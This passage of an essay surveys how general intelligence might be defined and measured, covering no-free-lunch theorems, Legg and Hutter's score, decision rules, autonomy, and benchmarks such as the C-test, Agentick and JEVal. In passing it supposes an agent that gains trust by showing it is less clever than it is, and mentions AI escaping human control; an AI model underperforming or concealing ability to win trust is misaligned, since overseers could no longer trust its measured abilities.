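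Wolpert does not claim that the real world is like this. The theorems imply that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the problems it is used on. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint show that when all the problems in a set are equally likely, algorithms tie if and only if shuffling the values of any problem in the set always produces a problem that is also in the set. Shuffling the heights in a landscape of smooth hills produces noise, so a set that contains only smooth landscapes fails this condition. They conclude that the kinds of problems that matter in practice are unlikely to meet it.

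Whether real problems favor simplicity is partly an empirical question. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, used trained neural networks to compress the labels in real datasets, and the labels in most of them shrank considerably. A string of random bits, by contrast, has at most a 1 in 512 chance of being compressible by ten bits or more. The paper also reports that the language model GPT-3 assigns higher probability to simpler number sequences, as do untrained language models. Networks designed for images even worked on tabular data, such as records of airline delays.

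This is good evidence that a preference for simplicity helps in many fields, but it doesn't single out the weights 2^(−K), and the datasets people collect may be unusually regular. The evidence also relies on past patterns continuing, which is part of what needs justifying. Wolpert says that attempts to refute the theorems with the theory behind Kolmogorov complexity just assume a particular distribution of problems. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) raises the more basic question of why one should postulate any distribution at all, uniform or not.

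Dominitz and Manski know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They object that people disagree about what "simple" means, and that simplicity and complexity coexist throughout nature, where elementary particles combine into galaxies and organic molecules into mammals. The first objection is only partly right, because Kolmogorov complexity is an exact measure once one chooses a language. The examples from nature are weak evidence, because a short program can generate a very complicated world. But they are right that the preference for simplicity needs an argument, and the data on compression provide only a partial one.

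### Three rules, three choices

Even when everyone agrees on the set of possible situations, an agent that doesn't know which one it is in needs a decision rule. Suppose there are two possible states of the world and three actions, with these payoffs:

| Action | State 1 | State 2 | Average at even odds | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| b | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
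| c | 7 | 2 | 4.5 | 2 | 3 |

No action is dominated. An agent that maximizes expected value and considers the states equally likely picks a. The maximin rule, which looks for the best worst case, picks b. The minimax-regret rule, which looks for the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best action in each state, picks c. Action c earns 3 less than the best action in state 1 and 2 less in state 2, so its largest shortfall is 3, compared with 4 for a and 6 for b.

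Expected value can't reproduce all the choices of the cautious rules, even with more pessimistic odds. It favors b if state 1 has a probability below 40 percent and a if the probability is above 40 percent. At exactly 40 percent all three actions average 4, so no odds make c the single best choice. An examiner who judged choices by expected value would therefore never have a reason to prefer c, even though it is the only action that guarantees a result within 3 of the best.

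Dominitz and Manski have argued elsewhere for minimax regret, but they don't consider any of these rules more intelligent than the others. Legg and Hutter's score uses the first rule, because it is an expected value with the weights 2^(−K) acting as probabilities. The other rules could also rank agents, without weights. The generalist's worst result is better than the specialist's. The specialist falls short of the better agent in an environment by up to 0.6, and the generalist by up to 0.4. The generalist therefore ranks higher by both measures, regardless of the description lengths.

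But these cautious rules don't work when applied to all computable environments. One such environment gives zero reward whatever the agent does, so every agent has the same worst case. For any agent that doesn't choose at random, another environment punishes its first action forever and rewards all the alternatives, so its largest regret is the maximum of 1. The rules can be used to compare such agents only if the set of environments is narrowed first.

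The decision rule is not entirely settled even within the theory of AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter note that if AIXI's missing probability represents ignorance, its beliefs amount to a set of probability distributions. It then needs a rule for choosing actions when those distributions disagree, unless one rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

### Intelligence as knowing what is possible

Dominitz and Manski propose that intelligence is a general ability "to specify a realistic state space", which means drawing up the list of possible states before applying any decision rule. They don't think it lies in computing power, since nobody calls an abacus intelligent for speeding up arithmetic.

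The trip to the station shows two ways this can go wrong. A traveller who is certain that the road is clear sees no point in walking, and misses the train on a bad day. Dominitz and Manski call such unfounded confidence "incredible certitude". Another traveller might take seriously a bizarre possibility in which this bus vanishes but the next one arrives early. The next bus is then no longer dominated, so the traveller has to weigh up an option that deserved no thought. Dominitz and Manski call someone who ignores credible information in this way a nihilist.

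The proposal captures something that the formula leaves out, because Legg and Hutter supply the list of possible environments in advance. But Dominitz and Manski admit that without more detail, their definition only moves the vagueness from "intelligence" to "realistic" and "credible".

They make it more concrete with the problem of missing data. Suppose a pollster wants to know what share of voters support a candidate, but only a fraction *r* of the people contacted reply. Among those who do, a share *m* support the candidate. Support among the rest could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, so all the poll establishes about the whole population is that support lies in the interval

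[*m* · *r*, *m* · *r* + (1 − *r*)]

The interval's width is 1 − *r*, the share of people who didn't answer. Contacting more people doesn't narrow it if the same proportion reply. In a US poll from May 2024, 54.4 percent of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4 percent of those contacted had responded. Leaving sampling error aside, support among all voters could have been from 0.7 to 99.4 percent.

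Pollsters usually get a single number, here 54.4 percent, by assuming that data are "missing at random", which means that people who don't reply have the same preferences, on average, as similar people who do. Dominitz and Manski consider this another case of incredible certitude. They prefer to assume a limit on how far people who reply and people who don't differ. If the limit were 5 percentage points, for example, the interval would run from about 49 to 59 percent, which is informative but doesn't settle whether the candidate has a majority. It is hard to find a limit that the evidence can support.

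The same formula applies to medical treatments, because nobody can observe how a patient would have done on the treatment they did not receive. Suppose 30 percent of patients choose a drug and 60 percent of those recover. If everyone had taken it, the recovery rate could have been anything from 18 to 88 percent. An ideal randomized trial solves this problem by making the treated and untreated groups comparable, but in real trials some patients drop out or don't take what they are given.

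Dominitz and Manski doubt that AI of the current kind will do better than people at finding credible assumptions for such problems. As far as they know, machine-learning researchers mostly fill in missing values by assuming the data are missing at random, and they found no published machine-learning work that reports an interval instead of a single estimate. They also worry that researchers trust this assumption more as they add variables, though this has no general justification. They acknowledge that companies may have unpublished methods, and that some future form of AI may find an approach no human would imagine.

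Their evidence is about how researchers handle gaps in data, not what a trained system can do when asked to analyze a poll. They report no test that gives people and AI systems the same problem. Some recent achievements also count against a broad doubt about current AI's ability to reason. Genewein and colleagues list a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, as well as systems in which many agents propose and compare new uses for existing drugs. But the mathematical results are only indirect evidence about this kind of judgment, because a computer can check a proof, while an assumption about people who never answered a poll is much harder to check. A fairer test would be to ask people and AI systems for ranges before an election and see whose were narrow and still contained the result.

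### Is AGI always relative to a set of tasks?

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) generalizes the dependence on weights, claiming that "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until one specifies a family of tasks, how likely each task is, how to measure performance, and what resources the system may use. Majumdar's definition has nine requirements, including breadth, transfer of learning to new tasks, and well-founded confidence. Breadth requires the system to succeed on all but a small share of the tasks, weighted by their probability.

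The main proof uses two tasks, one that the system does well and one that it does badly. The system can qualify if only the first task ever comes up, but it fails if only the second does. This is correct but not surprising, since almost any claim about average performance depends on what one averages over.

Majumdar also argues that AGI is fragile because "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution of tasks can make a system lose the label, but the proof doesn't show this. An arbitrarily small change can disqualify only a system that already fails as often as the definition allows. Suppose the definition tolerates failure on 5 percent of tasks and a system rarely fails. Moving 1 percent of the probability onto a task it always fails won't disqualify it, though moving 6 percent will.

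Another theorem shows that, over a finite set of tasks, a system's lowest possible average under any weighting equals its result on its worst task, because the least favorable weighting puts everything on that task. A system that does well on every task in the set therefore passes under every distribution over those tasks, although the choice of tasks still matters. For example, the generalist averages 0.6 however one divides the probability among the three environments, while the specialist's average can fall to 0. Majumdar draws a less optimistic conclusion from the theorem, that no definition of AGI based on average performance can be independent of the distribution.

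### Choosing the weights or varying them

One response is to weight environments by how much people care about them. Genewein and colleagues argue that excluding environments people don't care about would introduce strong assumptions, at least implicitly. They suggest that choosing a different language for the complexity measure would be a gentler way to get a similar effect. Theorists often treat that choice as irrelevant, but Genewein and colleagues accept that it may matter in practice. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a general predictor on it. The choice of data then largely takes over the role that the choice of language had in the formula.

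*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that the tasks people do are not a natural standard, because human intelligence is itself a collection of specialized abilities shaped by the pressures humans faced. It proposes judging systems by how fast they adapt to "important" tasks, whether or not humans can do them. This still involves choosing weights, because someone has to decide which tasks are important.

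*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) suggests that the dependence on programming language could be an advantage, because there are many kinds of intelligence. To measure intelligence at chess, for example, one could choose a language in which chess-related environments are the easiest to program. This replaces a single number for intelligence with several, each with a clearer meaning.

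Evaluators can also report results under several weightings, or work out which weightings would change the ranking. In the example, the specialist beats the generalist only if A's weight exceeds B's weight plus one and a half times C's. Readers who know this can apply their own view of what matters, which they can't do with the scores of 0.275 and 0.244 alone.

Sometimes every weighting gives the same ranking. For example, an agent that scored 0.7 in all three environments would beat the generalist whatever the weights. This can happen only if the set of environments is limited. Leike and Hutter prove that if the set includes all computable environments, no agent can do at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one, because for any agent one can construct an environment that rewards its choices and punishes different ones.

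## Is strong decision-making necessary or sufficient for general intelligence?

Strong decision-making is sufficient for general intelligence if every strong decision-maker is generally intelligent, and necessary if every generally intelligent system is a strong decision-maker. One convincing counterexample would refute either claim. If the set of environments is wide and "strength" means what the system could achieve if it tried, most of the usual counterexamples do not refute the definition as an account of what a system can get done, though they are a bigger problem for it as an account of thought.

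### Strong systems that may not be intelligent

Strong decision-making, as defined here, requires success across a wide set of environments, so a chess engine is not a counterexample to the claim that it is sufficient for general intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) attributes the narrowness of programs like Deep Blue to their design, since they lack the data and architecture to succeed in other domains.

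Such systems consider only a narrow range of actions, even when the goal is to win their own game. LessWrong's *General intelligence*, a reference entry on a forum about rationality and AI, uses a match between AlphaGo and the professional player Lee Sedol as an example. A prank phone call the night before could improve AlphaGo's odds by leaving Lee tired, but AlphaGo could never choose this because it can plan only in terms of legal Go moves. A general system with the same goal could learn about people, sleep and telephones.

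The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a harder case, in which a machine converses by looking up its replies. Two people can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Suppose a large team lists every one in which one party always responds sensibly, perhaps by working out what a particular person would say, and stores the list in a machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

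This machine has a sensible response to anything the judge might type, yet Block gives it "the intelligence of a toaster". The intelligence it displays belongs to the programmers. Block compares the machine to someone who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. This produces brilliant chess but is no evidence of talent. The argument also applies to physical action. If a robot's senses can deliver only a finite number of different signals, programmers could in principle list a response to every sequence of them, and the robot would act as sensibly as a person in any situation.

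If there are finitely many possible observations and actions, a large enough table of AIXI's moves could come arbitrarily close to the top score on Legg and Hutter's measure, despite the variety of environments it covers. The total reward in each environment is at most 1, so nearly all the reward an agent can expect there comes within some finite number of rounds. Nearly all the weight in the score also falls on a finite number of environments.

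Legg and Hutter accept this, saying they don't care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an "unfeasibly gigantic look-up table", because what matters is how well it works. They disagree with Block less than it seems, because they use "intelligent" differently. Block uses it to mean having thought or reason, and explicitly not in the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. Legg and Hutter are measuring something closer to that comparative sense. Block's machine is a good reason to deny that success in every situation is sufficient for thought, but it doesn't affect the claim about achieving goals.

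The machine is also impossible to build. If the judge had only ten possible remarks at each of fifty turns, the list would need 10^50 entries, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. Any real system that does well across a wide range of situations must work out most of its responses some other way. Block suggests that intelligence may also require using general principles of learning and problem solving, and in practice strength across a wide range of situations is good evidence that a system uses them. A table that covers only the questions on a known test is easy to build, but it is strong only on that test.

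Brute computation raises a similar doubt, whether in Deep Blue's search for moves or in the computable version of AIXI. Many people hesitate to call that intelligence. One reply is to put a clock in the environment. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment waits for the agent's next action however long it takes. But a train leaves on time whether or not the traveller has finished thinking, and a system that needs a century to compare two routes will miss it. If a brute-force system still does well everywhere after time counts, the remaining complaint is about its cost or its style. (Someone who judges systems by how efficiently they learn would still object, but that is a rival definition.)

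### Intelligent systems that may not decide anything

A system that gave an excellent answer to any question, but otherwise sat idle and had no projects, would seem intelligent.

Someone could ask the system "What should I do next?" If its answers are as good as supposed, a person who follows them will catch trains, win at chess and run a company well. The system then has the ability to choose well, and a little software that carries out its answers would turn it into an agent. This argument doesn't cover a system that only predicts how people usually behave, which might recommend the average traveller's choice instead of the best one. It also doesn't establish that a good result on a test of prediction shows the wider ability. Legg and Hutter wrote that to succeed in the real world, one must be "more than an insightful spectator". They criticized an existing test, in which people or programs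 continue series such as a, d, g, j, because the test-taker never has to act.

A theorem-proving system makes decisions in an environment with exact rules, though it may seem only to reason. At most points in a proof many next steps are possible, and the system has to choose ones that lead to the goal. If it can only do mathematics, it is as narrow as a chess engine, so it isn't a counterexample to the claim that general intelligence requires strong decision-making. Even a system that could prove anything provable, including theorems about which action is best, would need someone to supply the premises. It could prove that the bus is the better choice if the chance of a jam is below 0.4, but not that the chance is below 0.4. Dominitz and Manski put judging which premises to believe at the center of intelligence, and a system that couldn't do it would have a large gap in its general intelligence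 as well as in its decisions.

A capable child who doesn't care about the test is a better counterexample than either machine.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

The AI researcher Richard Ngo once reworded Legg and Hutter's definition for non-technical readers as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks. A reader objected that this had changed the meaning, and gave the example of a child who works through Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of completing patterns of shapes, without any particular interest in it. Such a child may be good at the task without having it as a goal.

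Ngo replied that Legg and Hutter build the goal into the environment through the reward, so each environment is in effect a task. They also treat the agent's body as part of the environment. Ngo added the word "cognitive" to preserve this, because otherwise a physically stronger agent might seem to count as more intelligent.

Ngo is right about the framework, but the example of the child still stands. Legg and Hutter assume that the agent is trying to collect the reward. A real child has other goals and may not care about the examiner's marks. The formula measures what an agent does, so a child who doesn't care gets a low score.

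Suppose one child can solve 50 of 60 puzzles but attempts only a random half of them and solves 25. Another child attempts all 60 and solves 30. The second child solves 5 more puzzles, though the first would have solved 20 more than the second by attempting all 60.

Block distinguishes a system's disposition, which is what it would do in response to each input, from its capacity, which is what it would do if its internal state were also right, for instance if it wanted to succeed. A paralyzed person, or a machine programmed to believe that acting intelligently is against its interest, may have the capacity to act intelligently without the disposition.

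Decision-making strength is therefore not necessary for general intelligence if it means what a system tends to achieve, but it plausibly is necessary if it means what the system could achieve by trying. The second definition requires a rule for which internal changes count as trying. If learning counts, a child who would solve every puzzle after ten years of study can already solve them all. Only changes in motivation can count, with knowledge and skill held fixed. An examiner can motivate a child by offering a prize. For a language model, an evaluator might reword the instructions or train the model briefly on similar tasks, but it isn't always clear whether the training revealed an ability or added one.

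### Tools and permission

A measured result depends on a system's motivation, available actions and permissions as well as its ability to choose well. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to book the cheapest train to Edinburgh and it doesn't. The assistant may be unable to compare fares correctly, which is a limit on its ability to choose. It may instead be able to compare them but not be motivated to look past the first acceptable ticket. It may also have had no web browser, or have found the right ticket but lacked its owner's permission to pay.

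In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute transactions worth millions of dollars. The same model could be either. They point out that a model's profile as an agent may vary hugely with its environment and tools, and that adding memory can let it pursue goals for longer.

A test result therefore describes a model together with its harness, the software that governs its memory, tools and context during the test. If the assistant succeeds after gaining a browser, its overall decision-making strength has risen because the combined system can achieve more, but the model itself may not have become better at choosing. Evaluators should give every system the same tools if they want to compare models, or give each one the tools that suit it best if they want to find out what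 people could do with the models.

### Autonomy as a separate dimension

Some writers include autonomy in the definition of AGI. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy (independence of action), high generality and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A system may have some of these properties without the others, such as one that is highly capable but narrow, general but in need of constant human oversight, or autonomous but limited in scope.

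In Aguirre's full version, an AGI performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at least as well as top experts, without needing help or oversight. No human meets this standard. Aguirre wants governments to prevent systems with all three properties but allow powerful tools that lack at least one of them or have it only to a limited degree.

Several other schemes also treat autonomy separately. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which Legg co-wrote, adds a scale for autonomy to those for performance and generality. *Defining AI Agents* lists autonomy beside environmental interaction, learning, goal-directed behavior and coherence over time. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) treats autonomy as a matter of degree that depends partly on where people deploy the system. Its experimental scenarios vary an AI's autonomy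 while keeping its generality and the complexity of its goals the same.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Efficacy is how much an agent can affect its environment and how consequential that environment is. Goal complexity depends partly on how many subgoals the agent has to balance. Their examples are now old, but they show how an agent can score differently on each dimension.

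| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The car has more autonomy than ChatGPT-3.5 but less generality. Claude with tools matches ChatGPT-3.5 on generality and scores a point higher on everything else, but these are different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools. The scheme also has no separate scale for how well a system performs, so AlphaGo's mastery of Go is hard to see in its row.

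If these dimensions are separate, a high level of decision-making strength is not enough for AGI in Aguirre's sense. Strength over a wide set of environments covers intelligence and generality, but only part of autonomy. It covers the ability to continue without help, for example by noticing a mistake and deciding what to do about it, because this is a way of choosing well. A set of environments that includes long unsupervised tasks already tests this ability. Autonomy can also mean being allowed to continue without help, which decision-making strength does not measure because permission is not an ability.

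The scale in the table combines ability and permission. An agent at level 3 relies on a person for critical decisions, which might be because it can't make them or because it isn't allowed to. If permission counts, a company could turn a system into an AGI by removing an approval step, without changing the model. Counting permission makes sense for judging whether AI could replace people or escape their control, which is Aguirre's concern, but it makes less sense for judging how intelligent a system is, since restricting what people may do doesn't make them less intelligent. OpenAI's charter, which Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under that definition, a system that outperformed everyone but always asked before acting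 might not qualify. It seems better to leave permission out of the definition of general intelligence and report it separately.

### Is every task a decision?

The replies about the predictor and the theorem prover relied on redescribing what those systems do as choosing, which is possible for nearly any cognitive task. Recognizing a face means choosing a name, and translating a sentence means choosing words. LessWrong describes the cognitive job of any agent as selecting "policies or actions which lead to a more preferred outcome". Legg and Hutter's framework allows tasks to be redescribed by a fixed procedure, with the question as an observation, the answer as an action, and a reward for getting it right. But if every task counts as making decisions, calling a system good at decisions may mean only that it is good at tasks in general.

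The problem is worse if one infers a system's goals from its behavior. A stone that lies still chooses perfectly if lying still is its goal. One can invent a goal like this for any behavior, so every system would have the maximum strength and the definition would be empty. The working meaning avoids this because the examiner sets the same goals for every system in advance, and a stone would do badly at a goal such as catching a train.

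So the definition has content, though more of it comes from the wide set of environments than from the word "decision". The word still matters because one decision can affect later ones. A quiz with a hundred questions amounts to a hundred environments that last one round each, so no answer affects the next. When someone runs a company, an early choice changes which options are open later, and it may be worth giving up some profit to find out what customers want. A system could answer every quiz question correctly and still be poor at running a company. Calling the quiz a test of decisions does harm only if someone takes the score as evidence about longer problems.

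The reader who questioned Ngo's wording also pointed out that Legg and Hutter define intelligence as success, so by their definition becoming more intelligent can't make an agent less successful overall. Yet whether better thinking leads to better results seems to be an empirical question. For example, other agents might be more willing to trust an agent that can prove it isn't very clever, and that agent might then do better than a cleverer rival. It would be odd to call it the more intelligent of the two.

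Ngo liked this example and agreed that the definition could diverge from the ordinary idea of intelligence. Ngo also thought that a definition in terms of mental processes, such as planning and abstraction, would be more illuminating even if it ranked every agent in the same order, though neither of them offered one. The example is a weaker objection when the set of environments is wide, because an agent that gains from seeming simple will usually lose more across all the situations where trust doesn't matter. But it does show that "intelligence" in this definition means a kind of success, and that the definition doesn't explain why a system succeeds.

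### Does general intelligence exist?

The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," and calls AGI little more than "a very good marketing slogan". Different problems need different abilities, and these can conflict. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, but their minds are changing so fast that they are poor long-term planners. Gopnik expects similar trade-offs in machines.

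In the same article, the cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan argues that intelligence tests reflect the culture and conditions of their time. Schoolchildren now learn calculus and programming, which people a few hundred years ago couldn't have learned. Lupyan attributes this to humanity's accumulated knowledge and changes in what schools teach, and doesn't think the children are more intelligent than the adults of the past.

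Trade-offs like Gopnik's rule out a mind that is best at everything, but one mind can still be more general than another. LessWrong argues this by comparing humans with chimpanzees instead of with each other. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct. Humans can learn to build both, and they have also worked out relativity and built skyscrapers without an instinct for either. It would be a strange coincidence for one species to be better at so many tasks if those tasks had no mental work in common. Even tasks as different as captaining a ship and forging metal both involve planning in stages and correcting one's movements along the way.

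This kind of generality has limits. Suppose a task provides a hash, which is a scrambled fingerprint computed from a long random string, and asks for the original string. If the hash is secure, no general intelligence could answer, but a trivial program that already stores the string could.

The comparison with chimpanzees has weaknesses. No human could build a spacecraft without what earlier generations learned, so some of the gap comes from the accumulated knowledge Lupyan describes. But the fact that chimpanzees have accumulated nothing comparable also needs explaining. It is also only one comparison, and humans chose the tasks. It is better evidence that generality comes in degrees than that a single faculty underlies all human achievements.

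A definition based on decision-making strength only requires that general intelligence come in degrees. A system made of a thousand specialized parts would count as generally intelligent if the parts together chose well across a wide enough range of situations. Gopnik may be right that no single ability produces all intelligent behavior, and the trade-offs she describes may limit how well any system of a given size can do. Even so, one system could still make good choices in far more situations than another.

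## How well do AI systems do when their decisions are tested directly?

AI systems in 2026 usually choose well when they have the relevant facts and a list of options. They are less reliable when they make many choices in a row, although the best model tested now chooses better than human experts in one kind of research work. The tests that follow Legg and Hutter's formula most closely are older than these systems. Researchers tried them on simple learning programs and, in one case, on people.

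### Sampling environments at random

Legg and Hutter's score covers infinitely many environments, but Legg and Veness estimated it from a random sample, using randomly generated programs as environments. The generator produces short programs more often, so the sampling already applies the score's weights. The estimate is therefore the agent's average reward over the sample, and the tester doesn't have to calculate *K*. However, the tester learns the length of only one program for each environment, which doesn't show how complex the environment is.

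In Legg and Veness's version, a program reads the agent's past actions and writes a reward and an observation. They discard programs that exceed a time limit. They run each program twice, with all the rewards reversed the second time, so that an agent that acts at random scores zero.

The expected ranking held on runs of 100,000 rounds, where MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, came first. MC-AIXI did not lead on shorter runs, apparently because its detailed model of the world takes longer to learn. The ranking can therefore change with the length of a run, as it can with the choice of programming language. The environments also have little to do with everyday life. Legg and Veness found the shortest ones not very interesting and many of those with programs of about 30 symbols incomprehensible.

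### A test that adapts to the agent

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, proposed a test for any person, animal or machine, however clever or fast. They call it an "anytime" test because an examiner can stop it at any moment and get an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. It begins with the simplest environments and gives the agent perhaps a microsecond in each. The environments get harder after a success and easier after a failure, and the time allowed grows until the agent can act at its own pace. The test never repeats an environment, so memorizing them doesn't help.

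In each environment, an agent that acts at random must average zero reward, and no sequence of actions may leave the agent stuck with permanent rewards or punishments. The second condition rules out the "hell" environments that Leike and Hutter used to distort the universal intelligence score. It also prevents the test from measuring how well an agent avoids permanent mistakes, which happen in real life.

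In a timed test, an agent could act at random until it happened to be ahead, then stop and keep its good average. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe prevent this by counting fewer of the agent's early actions the longer it sits idle. If it takes ten actions in the first half of the available time and none in the second, only the first five count.

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) tried a simplified version of the test that didn't adapt. Each exercise had three to nine connected cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved between the cells in repeating patterns, one leaving rewards and the other punishments. The player had 20 to 80 moves to work out which was which and collect as much reward as possible. Twenty people from a university department averaged 0.237 on a scale from −1 to 1. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of the estimated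 reward for each action in each situation, averaged 0.259, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had tuned Q-learning's settings in advance on similar environments, which gave it an advantage, and they thought the test was probably not general enough. So they did not conclude that Q-learning is as intelligent as a university researcher. Legg and Veness suspect that simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) concludes that the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly".

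That seems right, since Q-learning on its own can do almost nothing else that people do. But if researchers trust a test only when it gives the ranking they expect, the test can't do much to settle a disputed ranking.

### Sequences with a known difficulty

In the C-test, which dates from 1998, the test-taker continues a series of letters. A computer generates each series with a short program, and the length of the shortest program that produces the series sets its difficulty. The test excludes any series with two equally good continuations. For example, *a, b, b, c, c* could continue with *c*, if each letter appears one more time than the letter before it, or with *d*, if every letter after *a* appears twice.

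Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, rebuilt the test around language models. A series can now draw on general knowledge, such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", which lists Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy. The programs are hints in plain English, and a small language model runs them. The difficulty of a series, in bits, is

difficulty = bits in the cheapest hint that works + log₂ (tokens needed to work out the answer)

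Tokens are the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. A hint adds more bits to the difficulty when the small model gives it a lower probability, based on the part of the series already shown. Suppose the model gives the best hint a probability of 1 in 1,024, which adds 10 bits, and then writes 4,096 tokens before it reaches the answer, which adds 12. The difficulty is 22 bits. If the model can continue the series without a hint, as with 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, only the number of tokens it writes counts toward the difficulty.

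To make a series, one language model invents a rule and another checks that the rule gives the same terms each time. The first model then looks for rival rules that fit the visible terms but continue differently. For example, the first letters of the chemical symbols begin *H, H, L, B, B, C*, and a rival rule could repeat those six letters forever. The procedure reveals more terms until no rival rule that fits is about as simple as the intended one. Finally, a small model must continue the series correctly when given a hint. When the small model was Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion parameters, 51 of the 151 original series passed every check.

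The procedure can produce problems too hard for any current system because it starts from the answer. Running a rule is easier than guessing it, so a weak model can set problems for a much stronger one. Hernández-Orallo gave the 51 series to twelve models, which had to supply the next five terms without a mistake. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest, had an estimated success rate above two-thirds for series with a difficulty of up to 129 bits and below one-third from 190 bits. The corresponding figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 were 69 and 105 bits. The hardest series was 380 bits, so the set could also test better models, though it has few series close to that difficulty.

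Difficulty predicted success well, with a rank correlation of −0.79 across all the models. Much of that correlation doesn't depend on the full theory, since it is still −0.78 without the working time and −0.68 using only the improbability of the visible terms. The difficulty in bits is only an upper limit, because an undiscovered hint might lower it. It also depends on which small model is used to measure it. Qwen3-8B, a weaker model from the same family, could certify only 32 series and gave some of them higher difficulty scores.

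The new C-test still depends on a programming language, but it replaces an arbitrary language with one shaped by human culture. Hernández-Orallo notes that this culture is mostly English-speaking and Western. Like the original, the new test leaves out action, so the test-taker never has to explore.

### Thirty-seven tasks on a grid

*Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) tests agents on 37 tasks in which they move around a grid, for example to find keys, push boxes or herd sheep. The tasks fall into six categories: navigation, planning, reasoning, memory, generalization and multi-agent coordination. A program generates a new layout for every episode at one of four levels of difficulty. Agentick resembles ARC-AGI-3, a set of grid games built to test learning, but Agentick reports a separate score for each category.

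The score for a task compares the agent with two reference points:

score = (agent's reward − random agent's reward) ÷ (reference solver's reward − random agent's reward)

The reference solver is a program written for that task. If a random agent earns 2, the solver earns 12 and the tested agent earns 7, the score is 0.5.

Berseth compared 31 setups over 108,550 episodes. Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, scored highest overall (0.447) after training on 250,000 examples of the solvers' moves. It also led in navigation, planning, reasoning and memory. GPT-5 mini, which had no training on these tasks, scored 0.309 overall but led in generalization with 0.437. PPO, a method that learns by trial and error, led in multi-agent coordination with 0.432.

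These agents were trained very differently. The PPO entry is 148 separate programs, one for each task at each level of difficulty, so its overall score of 0.287 isn't the score of a single general agent. The fine-tuned model had seen expert play on the same kinds of task, though in different layouts. Its lead is good evidence that a small model can learn these tasks but weak evidence that it would handle unfamiliar ones. The fine-tuned model scored 0.350 in generalization, where agents must infer new rules or adapt when the rules change.

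The overall score also depends on how much each task counts. The leader's 0.447 is the average of its six category scores, so each of the three generalization tasks counts three times as much as each of the nine planning tasks. If every task counted equally, the same results would give about 0.475.

The harness had an even larger effect. Without special training, Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.023 when it had to name a move at once and 0.228 when it could reason briefly first. Once the model had been trained on the solvers' moves, reasoning first made almost no difference. Both harnesses showed a language model only the current state of the grid, with no record of earlier moves, so a low score on a memory task may be due to the harness.

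Berseth could afford to test only the cheaper commercial models, so the results don't show the limits of AI in 2026. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 failed every time on several hard puzzles, such as switching off a grid of connected lights. The opponents and partners in the multi-agent tasks follow fixed scripts, which makes these tasks easier in one respect than a strategic game against someone who adapts.

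### Choosing from a list

Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI, makes decisions without writing text. It receives a situation, a question and a list of possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer. *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces JEVal, a benchmark for comparing such models with ordinary language models. It contains 11,257 decisions from 36 existing datasets, in areas such as law, medicine and the use of software tools. The results below cover the 10,938 questions that ask for a choice or a true-or-false judgment.

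| | Correct | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 80.9% | 0.116 |
| SII-Decision-27B | 79.2% | 0.015 |
| Jev | 78.4% | 0.053 |
| Kev-0.8B | 49.6% | 0.043 |

Duan and colleagues trained the decision model SII-Decision-27B themselves. Kev-0.8B is a very small decision model. GPT-6 Luna answered without reasoning first, so it might do better with more time.

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. To find the calibration error, Duan and colleagues group answers by confidence and average the gaps between each group's confidence and accuracy. A group with 80 percent confidence and 70 percent correct answers has a gap of 0.1. Kev-0.8B has a smaller calibration error than Jev but gets half the questions wrong, so calibration error alone is not enough to measure good judgment.

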